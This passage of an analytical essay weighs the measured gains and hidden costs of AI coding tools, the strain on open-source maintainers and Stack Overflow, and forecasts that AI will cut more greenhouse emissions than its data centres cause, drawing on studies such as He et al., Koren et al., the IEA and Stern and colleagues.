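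Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Pull requests with a written human review also took longer. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure before the rush, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 in 2026.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (a revert) fell slightly over the same period. This is the best evidence that lighter review did no obvious harm, but reverts are a crude measure because they happen only when someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. He et al. say their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a slow one.

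### Putting the omitted costs back

Claude Code spending per developer at the company rose 20-fold, from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If AI caused a 1.46-fold increase, about 14 of each developer's 44 pull requests were extra, and each extra one cost about $61. At the $50 to $150 an hour that METR paid, an extra pull request has to be worth between 24 and 73 minutes of a developer's time to cover that cost, and most probably are. But the cost per pull request is rising quickly, and the spending figures exclude wages and a second AI tool that the company dropped in February 2026.

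Nobody recorded how many hours reviewers spent, but the data allow a rough estimate of the time needed to keep up the old standard. To raise the share of pull requests that get a reviewer's comments from 21% back to 39%, the company would need about eight more such reviews per developer each month. At half an hour each, they would take four hours a month, which is small compared with the gain. At two hours each, they would take 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month. Review also isn't spread evenly, and senior engineers are likely to do more of it. When the code goes to an open-source project, the reviewer may be a volunteer whose time no company counts.

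Rework is harder to measure. In a model that relates output to AI use, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. That would take fixes from 2.9 a month to about 7.5. If every added fix repaired a fault that AI had introduced, roughly a quarter of the extra pull requests would be rework. The true share is probably lower, because AI also makes it easier to fix old bugs. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a fix than with a new feature. However, the researchers sorted pull requests by title and couldn't classify a third of them.

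Weaker sources report much larger problems. Dubach cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and delivered software no better than before. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, summarises records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Tasks completed rose 34%, bugs per developer 54%, median time in review more than fivefold, and incidents per pull request 243%. The lines that developers rewrote within two weeks rose 861%. If that is a count of lines and not a share, much of the rise reflects how much more code AI writes. The blog gives no comparison group, and Faros sells tools for monitoring engineering teams. Still, an incident rate more than three times as high contrasts with flat reverts and would be worth checking at He's company, where the researchers had no incident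 data.

Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues counted security flaws, so their results allow only a break-even calculation for breaches. Suppose a firm has 100 developers who each produce 14 extra pull requests a month, worth an hour apiece. The firm gains 1,400 hours a month. A security breach that occupies ten people for a month takes about 1,600 hours, so one extra breach a year would cancel about a tenth of the gain, and one a month would cancel all of it. This counts only the firm's own time, not the losses of customers whose data leaked.

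### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

People who think these studies understate AI's benefits can point to large projects that developers have finished far faster with it. The best-documented is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had suffered from crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. The translation took 11 days with Claude, and Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year without it.

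Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest stage, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two other copies checked each piece of code with instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and run on either version, then showed whether the new code behaved like the old. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output, looked for problems and adjusted the instructions.

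Claude Code has run on the new version since June 17, about six weeks after the work began. It started up 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed", according to Sumner. Willison (2026) checked a copy of Claude Code in July and found signs that it already contained a version of Bun that was not yet generally released.

Willison (2026) notes that the published cost is about $165,000 in AI usage at list prices, or 31 cents per line. If a small team means four engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, the AI bill was about a fifth of the team's annual cost. The $165,000 covers only usage before the merge, so it leaves out Sumner's salary, any later repairs and the years of work that went into the tests. Some of the new code still bypasses Rust's safety checks. Sumner plans to reduce that gradually, so part of the benefit depends on future maintenance. Sumner used a model that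 the public couldn't yet buy, and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner says that the alternative to the rewrite was to keep Zig and enforce stricter coding rules, and that a year without improvements for users was not a realistic option. So the project didn't save a team-year of work, because nobody would have done that work. As with the researcher's dashboard, the benefit is the value of the new version, which Sumner judged to be worth less than a year's work by a team. That value comes from avoiding crashes and the time engineers would have spent chasing them.

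Bun's translation shows that human review isn't always the bottleneck. Nobody could read a million lines of new code in 11 days, but reading every line was unnecessary because the tests already defined correct behaviour. This works for translating a program, but a team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and somebody still has to decide what the software should do.

### Benefits that no release count includes

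He and colleagues would count the Bun rewrite as one pull request. Demirer and colleagues would count it as more than a million lines, some 6,500 commits and perhaps one release. If most of the value of AI coding is in work like this, the shrinkage from commits to releases exaggerates how much of the benefit disappears.

Several kinds of useful software never reach the last steps of the chain. Demirer and colleagues exclude tools that companies build for their own staff, and they measure developers' output only in public projects. In November 2025, public activity identified only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, although it captured 73% of those people's use of it. Fixes to online services can also go uncounted, because a company can repair a fault on its own servers without a numbered release or a download. The release estimate also drops everyone who had published nothing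 just before adoption, so it misses anyone who published their first program because AI made it possible.

Small private tools may be the largest gap in the accounting. A teacher who asks an AI to write a script that sorts homework files has made something useful that appears in no app store. If the script takes an hour to make and saves ten minutes a week, the teacher recovers that hour in six weeks. But if it breaks every month and takes an hour to repair, the repairs take more time than the 43 minutes or so that it saves each month. No study of merged pull requests would record either the time saved or the time spent on repairs.

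## Open-source projects and question-and-answer sites: losses outside the firm

Most code that an AI tool writes for a company depends on code that outsiders wrote and gave away. The company's productivity report counts the hours its own developers saved, but leaves out the hours volunteers elsewhere spent reading AI-written bug reports and the sales free projects lost because people didn't visit their websites.

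Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change, usually without paying. The Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 open-source packages, according to Learner's July 2026 article in the newspaper's weekend magazine. One of the most widely used projects is curl, which moves data across the internet for phones, cars and printers. Its maintainers, the people who keep the code working, estimate that its main component has more than 20 billion installations. For a long time its creator, Daniel Stenberg, was the only person working on it full time.

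### How a free project pays its way

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers usually get something back. A popular project helps its author find work. Learner traces a job at the Financial Times to a free tool that showed where rivers flow. Other maintainers sell support, consulting or a paid version of the product. Organisations also contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' time. Users report bugs, answer each other's questions and sometimes become maintainers.

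Many of these returns start when a person reads the documentation or asks a question. In "vibe coding", a person describes what they want and an AI agent picks the packages and puts them together, so the person may never learn which ones it used.

Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, shows how this can hurt a growing project. The company behind it sells commercial products, mostly to people who discover them while reading the documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, reported that Tailwind was more popular than ever but that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%. The company had just dismissed three of its four engineers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers* (2026). PPC Land reported that Wathan announced this while turning down a proposal to make the documentation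 easier for AI models to read.

Wathan blames AI, but lost visits can't fully explain the fall in revenue. If the remaining visitors had bought as much as before, revenue would have fallen 40%. It fell 80%, so each visit now brings in about a third of what it used to. Perhaps some customers now ask an AI for the designs they would once have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the product with coding agents. Tailwind may also have lost sales to competitors. Tech Issues Today (2026) describes financial contributions that followed news of the layoffs, but few projects get that kind of publicity.

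Some evidence comes from projects other than Tailwind. Learner describes experiments in which Koren's team tested six coding models. The packages the models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the human engagement that usually keeps a project going.

### When the supply of shared code falls

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of where this leads. A developer bears the cost of writing a program before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to publish it. Publishing adds the cost of documenting and maintaining the code. The developer publishes if the number of users multiplied by the reward per user covers that added cost. Better programs attract more users, and every published program makes the next one cheaper to write.

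In the model, AI makes existing packages easier to use, which also lowers the cost of writing new software, but people who use a package through an AI bring its maintainer no reward. If a share *v* of all use goes through AI, the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its old level.

The table applies the model's equations to a world where 70% of use goes through AI, using Koren and colleagues' preferred values. In the middle column, AI helps developers write code but users still deal with projects directly.

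| Change compared with no AI | Only developers use AI | Users do too, and AI use earns maintainers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs started | +16% | −74% |
| Programs published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published programs | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

To keep developers starting as many programs as before, the reward per user has to satisfy

$$\frac{\text{new reward}}{\text{old reward}} \ge (1-v)^{0.1}$$

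At 70% AI use, the right-hand side is 0.89, so the reward can fall by at most 11%. If all of a project's income depends on use, an AI user has to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. If AI users bring in nothing, at least 84% of income has to come from sources, such as grants, that don't depend on how people use the code.

Users can be better off even with fewer programs, though. By the same equations, they lose only when the reward falls below (1 − *v*)^0.5, or 55%, of its old level, which happens when an AI user brings in less than about 35% as much as a direct user. Between 35% and 84%, developers start fewer programs, but AI makes the remaining ones useful enough to compensate. In that range, an assessor would record a loss by counting programs but a gain by measuring the benefit to users.

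The predicted collapse also depends on how much AI helps. The preferred values, which Koren and colleagues took from experiments with older coding tools, imply that AI makes shared code about 1.5 times as useful at 70% use. If AI made it more than about 2.2 times as useful, users would be better off even if AI users paid maintainers nothing. The model excludes a gain that large by assuming that people switch more easily between AI and direct use of one package than between packages. The workers METR surveyed estimated that AI made their own work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which is not far below the 2.2 threshold.

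The predicted fall has not shown up yet either. Malo and colleagues find that people are still creating more public software, although such counts include many projects that nobody uses.

The model also holds the cost of publishing and upkeep constant. The number of published programs depends on the reward divided by that cost, so if AI cut the cost by 70% as well, the number wouldn't fall. So far, however, AI has increased the work for some maintainers.

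### Bug reports at curl

For years, curl paid outsiders who found real security flaws. Koren and colleagues cite Stenberg's estimate that 20% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were AI "slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that didn't exist. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

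"Since spring 2026 the slop reports are practically gone," Stenberg later wrote, describing the new challenge as a high volume of good reports. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. About 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Stenberg found that roughly another 43% described an ordinary bug. In total, roughly three in five reports pointed to something that needed fixing.

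Nobody has published the hours this takes. If each report needs three hours to read, reproduce and answer, one a day would take about 1,100 hours a year, well over half of a full-time job. At the confirmed rate, curl would fix around 55 vulnerabilities a year, and each fix protects an enormous number of devices. Unlike the slop, these reports probably do more good than harm overall, but the work of handling them falls almost entirely on a few people. By 12 June, curl had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with its next release, up from thirteen a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

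Maintainers also have to deal with unwanted code. InfoQ (2026) reported that the creator of Ghostty, a terminal program, banned AI-generated contributions and that the drawing tool tldraw now closes every outside pull request. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, writes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub has added an option to turn off pull requests entirely. Ghostty and tldraw may be stricter than most projects. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of 281 AI policies in popular projects, cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that most of 118 such policies were positive about AI.

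Some of this burden would exist without language models, though there would be fewer poor contributions. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, told Learner that before language models arrived, people were already running a spellchecker over the documentation and submitting the result.

The loss of future maintainers could matter more than the lost hours. Someone who fixed small faults by hand gradually learned how a project worked and might later help run it. Steve Ruiz, who created tldraw, doubts that people who point an AI tool at the code will learn it the same way. If Ruiz is right, the loss will become apparent only when a project's maintainer leaves and nobody can take over.

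### Questions that programmers no longer post

Programmers used to get much of their help from Stack Overflow, a public website where people ask coding questions and anyone can read the answers. New questions peaked at 207,000 in March 2014 and had already fallen by nearly half when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who simply compared the numbers before and after the release would therefore blame AI for a decline that was already well under way.

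*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares Stack Overflow with four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT, namely its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. The comparison is meant to separate ChatGPT's effect from a general loss of interest in question-and-answer sites, which should have affected all five. Posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6% relative to the others, and the later published estimate is about 25% within six months. The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, the five sites would have continued to move together.

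Malo and colleagues report that Stack Overflow received 986 new questions in September 2026, 99.1% fewer than the 2022 level of about 110,000 a month. The comparison with other sites covers only the first few months of this decline. Between the peak and ChatGPT's release, questions fell by about 7% a year. At that rate the site would still receive roughly 80,000 a month, so the earlier trend explains little of the later drop. AI may not account for all of the rest, because a shrinking site also drives people away. Learner reports that the share of questions receiving a response has halved from about 80%.

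The remaining questions are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found that basic ones fell from about a third of the total before generative AI to 6.7% three years after its release. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, which means advanced questions rose from 13% to 58%. If the same mix held in September 2026, the number of advanced questions, the site's most valuable, still fell from more than 14,000 a month in 2022 to fewer than 600 that month.

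Other communities have fared much better than Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with control communities, and its margin of error rules out a decline larger than 3.4%. It lists other studies that found larger declines, including one of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. Applying Stack Overflow's loss to every forum would greatly exaggerate the damage.

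A fall in posts is also a poor measure of the harm to people who need help. Many programmers only ever searched for answers, and if a chatbot now gives them the right one in seconds, their gains don't show up in post counts. The loss falls on later readers with a problem, perhaps involving a new tool or a rare fault, that the AI can't solve and nobody has solved in public. Before AI, one person's public question could have helped all of them.

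Wachs, who worked on the 2023 comparison, at first wondered whether AI models would get worse as the supply of public answers they learn from shrank. He now thinks people still produce this information, but in private conversations with chatbots, from which OpenAI and Anthropic "learn a lot". On that view, much of the knowledge has moved from a public archive to a few companies. Their customers can still benefit from it, but a competitor, a researcher or someone who can't pay for the best model may not.

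### Flaws that AI finds and fixes

AI companies and security researchers have also improved shared code that they don't own. The largest example is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software. It covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests shared code by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash.

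Fuzzing can show that a program doesn't crash on the inputs tested, but not that it won't crash on others. Claude turned the existing tests into exact mathematical statements that the program won't crash on any input up to a set size, then wrote proofs of those statements that a computer can check line by line. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), so no person could have reviewed them all. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured data files.

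The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and phones use other chips, for which the compiled code is different. A library proved not to crash can still return a wrong answer. Even so, a proof covering every input in that range is much stronger than a test, and maintainers received it without doing the work themselves.

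A list of findings without fixes is less helpful to a project. One AI scan of curl that Stenberg reviewed produced 45 findings. Five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one gave advice that would have created the flaw it described. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl in June and delivered 22 issues, of which curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. Both lists were useful to curl's users, but somebody at curl had to sort through them.

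The value of this work depends on who would otherwise have found the flaws. Before AI, many bugs stayed hidden from attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic now describes AI as able to find and exploit bugs easily, so some of what AI does for defenders only cancels a danger that AI has created. An assessment of one defensive project can reasonably take AI-equipped attackers as given, but an assessment of AI as a whole has to count both the harm from attackers' use of AI and the benefit to defenders.

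### Setting the gains against the losses

The hours lost and saved are the easiest part to compare. If a report takes three hours to handle and 15% describe a vulnerability, curl's maintainers spend about 20 hours for each one they confirm. The breach in the earlier coding example took up about 1,600 hours of a firm's time. On those assumptions, the reports save as many hours as they take if one confirmed vulnerability in 80 would otherwise have led to such a breach, before counting the ordinary bugs. That calculation combines everyone's hours, but Stenberg and the volunteers themselves only have more work.

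Tailwind's lost revenue, like ride-hailing drivers' lost pay, is partly a transfer, in this case to its former customers and perhaps to AI companies. Society loses the value of the work the three engineers would have done on Tailwind, minus the value of whatever they do now.

Packages never written, answers never posted and maintainers who never joined leave no record, so an assessor cannot count them. For packages, the 35% threshold in Koren's model at least suggests measuring how much a project earns from a user who comes through an AI tool compared with a direct user. AI companies could help, since their tools already identify the packages they import. Koren and colleagues also propose paying maintainers a share of AI subscription revenue according to how much their packages are used, much as Spotify pays musicians.

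## Global forecasts that AI will cut more emissions than it causes

The assessments so far each concern one tool or one industry, but some companies and researchers forecast the effect of AI as a whole on the climate. Three widely repeated forecasts suggest that AI could cut far more greenhouse gas emissions than its data centres cause.

In late 2023, Google began claiming that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide adoption of existing AI tools could save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors.

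| | Google | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | 5% to 10% of global emissions by 2030 | 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes in 2035 |
| Baseline | Not stated | Governments' present policies | Governments keep their announced climate pledges |
| Adoption | "Scaling" proven tools, at no stated rate | Known tools spread across whole sectors | Market shares read off a curve |
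| Sectors | The whole economy | Industry, transport, buildings | Power, meat and dairy, cars |
| Rebound | Not mentioned | Explored, but not subtracted from the total | Left out |
| Data-centre emissions set against the saving | None | About 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes |

The IEA and Stern and colleagues mostly cover different sectors, with only cars in both, so their totals aren't competing estimates. Adding the totals would also be wrong, because part of the IEA's total comes from using less electricity, and that part shrinks if AI also makes electricity cleaner, as Stern and colleagues expect.

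### Google's 5% to 10%

Google said the cut could come from "scaling currently proven applications and technology". Its chief sustainability officer made the claim in a co-written op-ed, and newspapers and some academic papers then quoted it, according to SEJ's *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*. Google repeated the claim in April 2025 in policy proposals for the European Union.

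Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced the figure's citations to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients.

Stern and colleagues convert the 5% to 10% into 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year, which implies a baseline of about 53 billion tonnes. That is roughly all the greenhouse gases that people emit in a year, including methane from cattle and rice fields. Extrapolating from clients to that total works only if everyone else can save the same proportion. A company that hires consultants to cut its emissions probably has more to cut, and more money to do it with, than a rice farmer, so the figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

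The low end of the forecast for 2030, four years from now, is 63 times the 41 million tonnes of emissions that Google says its products saved other people in 2025. Other companies' tools also save emissions, so the comparison doesn't refute the forecast.

Without a stated baseline, adoption rate or list of sectors, nobody can reconstruct the rest of this calculation. Stern and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Google and BCG estimate and about one by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC that put the saving at 1.5% to 4%. Neither estimate was peer-reviewed or had a fully disclosed method, and both came from companies that sell AI.

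### The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes

The IEA's forecast, the Widespread Adoption Case, takes the savings reported in case studies of existing AI tools and estimates the effect if whole sectors used them. It assumes, for example, that 50% to 70% of road freight adopts AI to run its fleets, depending on the country. The IEA also reports that better routes and driving save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's fuel. Together, those ranges imply a cut of 2.5% to 7% in road freight's emissions.

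Savings are 2% to 6% in energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement, and exceed 10% in some factories that make machinery and vehicles. In buildings, most of the saving comes from automatic control of heating and cooling, which the IEA says can save around 10% of the energy used.

The figure of 1.4 billion tonnes covers only the sectors that use energy, so it excludes any benefits AI might bring to wind and solar farms. It also excludes discoveries, such as better batteries, that AI might make over the next decade. But it also leaves out emissions from any extra oil and gas that AI helps companies extract.

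The weakest part of the forecast is its assumption of widespread adoption. The IEA writes that there is "currently no momentum" for adoption on that scale, and that the tools' total effect could still be marginal in 2035. It also describes today's savings as quite marginal, while data centres already emit about 180 million tonnes a year.

Case-study savings may also shrink in ordinary use. In the thermostat programme in Kingston, Ontario, the verified saving was 25% of the reported one. That was one small programme, but if every tool in the IEA's forecast fell short by the same proportion, the forecast saving of 1.4 billion tonnes would drop to 350 million. That happens to equal the data-centre emissions that the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* now forecasts for 2035.

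The IEA published a break-even of its own in 2025. For savings to match data-centre emissions in its central case, AI tools would have to reach about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry. That calculation leaves out rebound. If *S* is the full saving, *D* the emissions from data centres and *r* the share of the saving that rebound cancels, the share of the Widespread Adoption Case that has to come true is

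$$a^{*} = \frac{D}{S\,(1-r)}$$

The table uses the IEA's newer figure of 350 million tonnes for data centre emissions, and about 470 million for its highest case. The higher figure is a third of the full saving.

| Share of the saving lost to rebound | Adoption needed if data centres emit 350 million tonnes | Adoption needed if they emit 470 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 34% |
| 30% | 36% | 48% |
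| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 100% | Can't break even |

These figures describe a single year, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cumulative totals matter too. If data-centre emissions rose steadily from 180 million tonnes in 2024 to 350 million in 2035, and savings rose steadily from nothing to the 25% break-even, the two would be equal in 2035. Over the whole period, though, data centres would have emitted 3 billion tonnes and AI would have saved 2.1 billion. If the Widespread Adoption Case came true in full, the savings would add up to 8.4 billion tonnes, far more than the data centres would emit.

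Both calculations overstate AI's emissions because the IEA's figure covers all data-centre work, including video streaming and email. Joshi cites an estimate that AI itself emitted 33 to 80 million tonnes in 2025, less than half of what data centres emitted the year before.

### What the IEA says about rebound

In a video presentation at the launch of its 2025 report, quoted by Joshi, the IEA argued that even with rebound effects, the potential cuts would "far outweigh" the direct emissions. This argument depended on putting "the right conditions" in place for widespread use, and according to the report, those conditions aren't there.

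The IEA's written accounts are more cautious. The report explores low and high rebound but sets no upper limit on it, and says the size of the rebound is a key factor in AI's net impact on emissions. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, a shorter web version, warns that rebound could cancel out the savings, for example if people switch from public transport to driverless cars.

The IEA estimates that driverless cars save over 20% of fuel. When researchers lent Californian households a chauffeur to simulate having a driverless car, the households' car travel rose so much that it would take a fuel saving of 37.5% to offset the increase.

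A later IEA report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, April 2026), estimates that AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy in 2035, about as much as Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This estimate comes from the same analysis as the 1.4 billion tonnes, so it isn't independent evidence for that figure.

Spencer and Singh mostly add detail about obstacles. Most successes so far are individual case studies, and energy companies name a lack of digital skills as their biggest barrier. Many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on physical equipment, so they have little reason to buy software that would do the same job for less. Spencer and Singh expect AI in energy to stay small-scale unless governments and companies remove such barriers.

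The IEA declines to combine its estimates into one net figure because they differ so much in scope and certainty. It is most confident in its forecast of data-centre demand, which is based on server shipments and a list of actual building projects. Its estimate of the savings from AI is extrapolated from case studies, and the extra energy use that faster economic growth might bring is harder still to estimate. The IEA therefore includes data-centre demand in the scenarios of its main annual publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, but leaves out the savings from AI.

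This is a sounder position than the IEA's at the 2025 launch. The savings could be several times larger than data-centre emissions, but the IEA isn't confident enough in them to include them in its own scenarios.

### From market shares to tonnes

Stern and colleagues ask how much faster AI would make people adopt low-carbon products. They chose power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles (mainly cars), which together cause nearly half of global emissions. Their calculation has six steps.

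1. For each sector, they draw an S-shaped curve from the history of similar technologies. New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up.
2. They rate each low-carbon product on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. Each rating is one of five colours, worth from −2 (dark red) to +2 (dark green).
3. They use the ratings for 2023 to work out how much each of these conditions should count. Where several answers are possible, they pick the one that gives most weight to the condition experts consider most important, such as affordability in power.
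4. They combine the ratings into a maturity score, and the curve converts each score into a market share.
5. They rate every product for 2035 twice, once with AI and once without, and read off the two market shares.
6. They convert the difference between the shares into tonnes. For power and cars, they add what AI would save by making better use of the equipment.

Suppose, with invented weights, that affordability counts for 50% of a plant-based cheese's score, attractiveness for 30% and accessibility for 20%. Without AI, the cheese rates 0, −1 and +1 on these, for a score of −0.1. If AI helps chemists find a protein that tastes better, attractiveness might rise two colours to +1, and the score to 0.5. On the curve, that might raise the cheese's market share from 11% to 25%.

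AI's contribution in this example is the two colours, and someone has to judge that it is two rather than one or none, because a forecast for 2035 can't measure it. The method makes this judgement explicit, which is better than extrapolating from clients, but the emissions estimate is only as reliable as the ratings. Stern and colleagues haven't made their data openly available, so outsiders can't easily check how much a different rating would change the total.

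| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Raise the output of wind and solar farms by up to 20% | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make alternative proteins tastier and, in the higher case, as cheap as animal products | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars | Increase car sharing (0.4) and sales of electric cars (0.2) | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Food accounts for nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals. Without AI, alternative proteins reach 8% to 14% of the market by 2035. With AI they reach 18% to 33%, or 27% to 50% in the higher case. At the low end, a gain of ten percentage points saves 0.9 billion tonnes. Each point therefore saves about 0.09 billion tonnes, almost exactly 1% of the 8.7 billion tonnes that meat and dairy emitted in 2023. Unless livestock emissions would otherwise have grown, the calculation can subtract little for the emissions from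 making the alternatives.

The food saving also depends on what the new products displace. If a quarter of them replaced beans, or were eaten on top of the usual meat, the saving would fall by about a quarter, to between 0.7 and 2.3 billion tonnes.

Better forecasting and grid management can reduce wasted electricity, but they can't increase the sunlight that solar panels receive. If the recovered electricity replaced power from gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, saving the 1.8 billion tonnes forecast for the power sector would take 4,500 terawatt-hours a year, more than nine times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Replacing coal power would take about half as much.

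Stern and colleagues assume that AI will reduce the total distance cars travel by filling more seats. Evidence from California suggests the opposite for driverless cars, which travel empty for about 40% of their miles. The assumed saving is about 0.4 billion tonnes, an eighth of what light vehicles emitted in 2023. If AI increased driving by an eighth instead, and the extra cars were no cleaner than the rest, it would add about 0.4 billion tonnes.

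### What Stern and colleagues charge to AI

Their method of counting emissions is unfavourable to AI. They compare the emissions of all data centres and all AI, whatever its purpose, with savings in only three sectors, so they don't count the energy an AI system saves in a steelworks, for example. They also ignore the clean electricity that technology companies buy, and assume that data centres run on power as carbon-intensive as the world average.

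Their range of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes for data centres is also high. They assume electricity use grows at the same yearly rate from 2030 to 2035 as from 2022 to 2030. The IEA's central and highest cases both fall between their low and middle cases.

Combining the lowest savings with the highest data-centre emissions still leaves a net saving of 1.6 billion tonnes a year. If the estimate for power is right, its savings of 1.8 billion tonnes would exceed the 1.6 billion tonnes emitted by data centres even without any savings from food or cars.

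Rebound could change this, but Stern and colleagues leave it out, along with any effect of AI on high-emission activities such as oil extraction. These omitted effects would bring the net benefit to zero if they cancelled half of the savings in the least favourable combination, or about seven-eighths with the lowest data-centre emissions. Stern and colleagues note that second-order effects could also help, for instance if energy saved by AI went to machines that capture carbon dioxide. They conclude that counting such positive effects would probably make the saving significantly larger. That is true, but counting the negative effects would probably make it significantly smaller, and nobody has measured either.

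The effect of the baseline is less obvious. Stern and colleagues assume that governments keep their climate pledges, so much of the switch to clean power happens without AI. That leaves AI more wind and solar farms to improve, but less coal and gas to displace. The result would differ under the IEA's baseline of present policies, but whether it would be higher or lower isn't clear without rerunning the model.

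### Older AI and generative AI

All three forecasts treat AI as one technology. Much of the saving they predict comes from building controls and fleet-routing software, which are usually small systems trained for one job. But most of the growth in electricity demand comes from large models that generate text, images and video.

Joshi tested how common this mismatch is in published climate claims. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* says that six environmental organisations commissioned and published the work: Stand.earth, Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation. All six campaign on climate or technology, or fund work in those areas.

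Joshi picked eight prominent sources, all of which present AI as a net benefit to the climate: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the article by Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft documents and Google's 2025 environmental report. In September and October 2025, Joshi collected 154 separate claims from them that an AI application reduces emissions, and recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence cited for each.

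| Strongest evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Corporate websites and reports | 29% |
| News media, institutions or unpublished academic work | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Joshi classed 150 of the claims (97%) as being about "traditional" AI. The four about consumer generative AI all came from a 2023 Microsoft document. Joshi found no example of a tool like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

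The "traditional" label includes generative models trained for a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot limited to the reports of the UN's climate panel, and 17 claims whose type of AI was unclear. Even if all 17 were counted as generative AI, 86% of the claims would still concern other kinds.

The evidence score is a weaker result, because whether a claim cites academic research doesn't settle whether it is true. Stand.earth's headline calls 74% of the claims unproven, but the count shows only that they cite no published academic research. Joshi also coded the written examples, not the models that produce the global totals, so the study doesn't directly test the 1.4 billion tonnes or the 3.2 to 5.4 billion. The study also misreports one of these forecasts as a 36% cut in global emissions, whereas Stern and colleagues wrote that AI would bring their three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious climate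 path.

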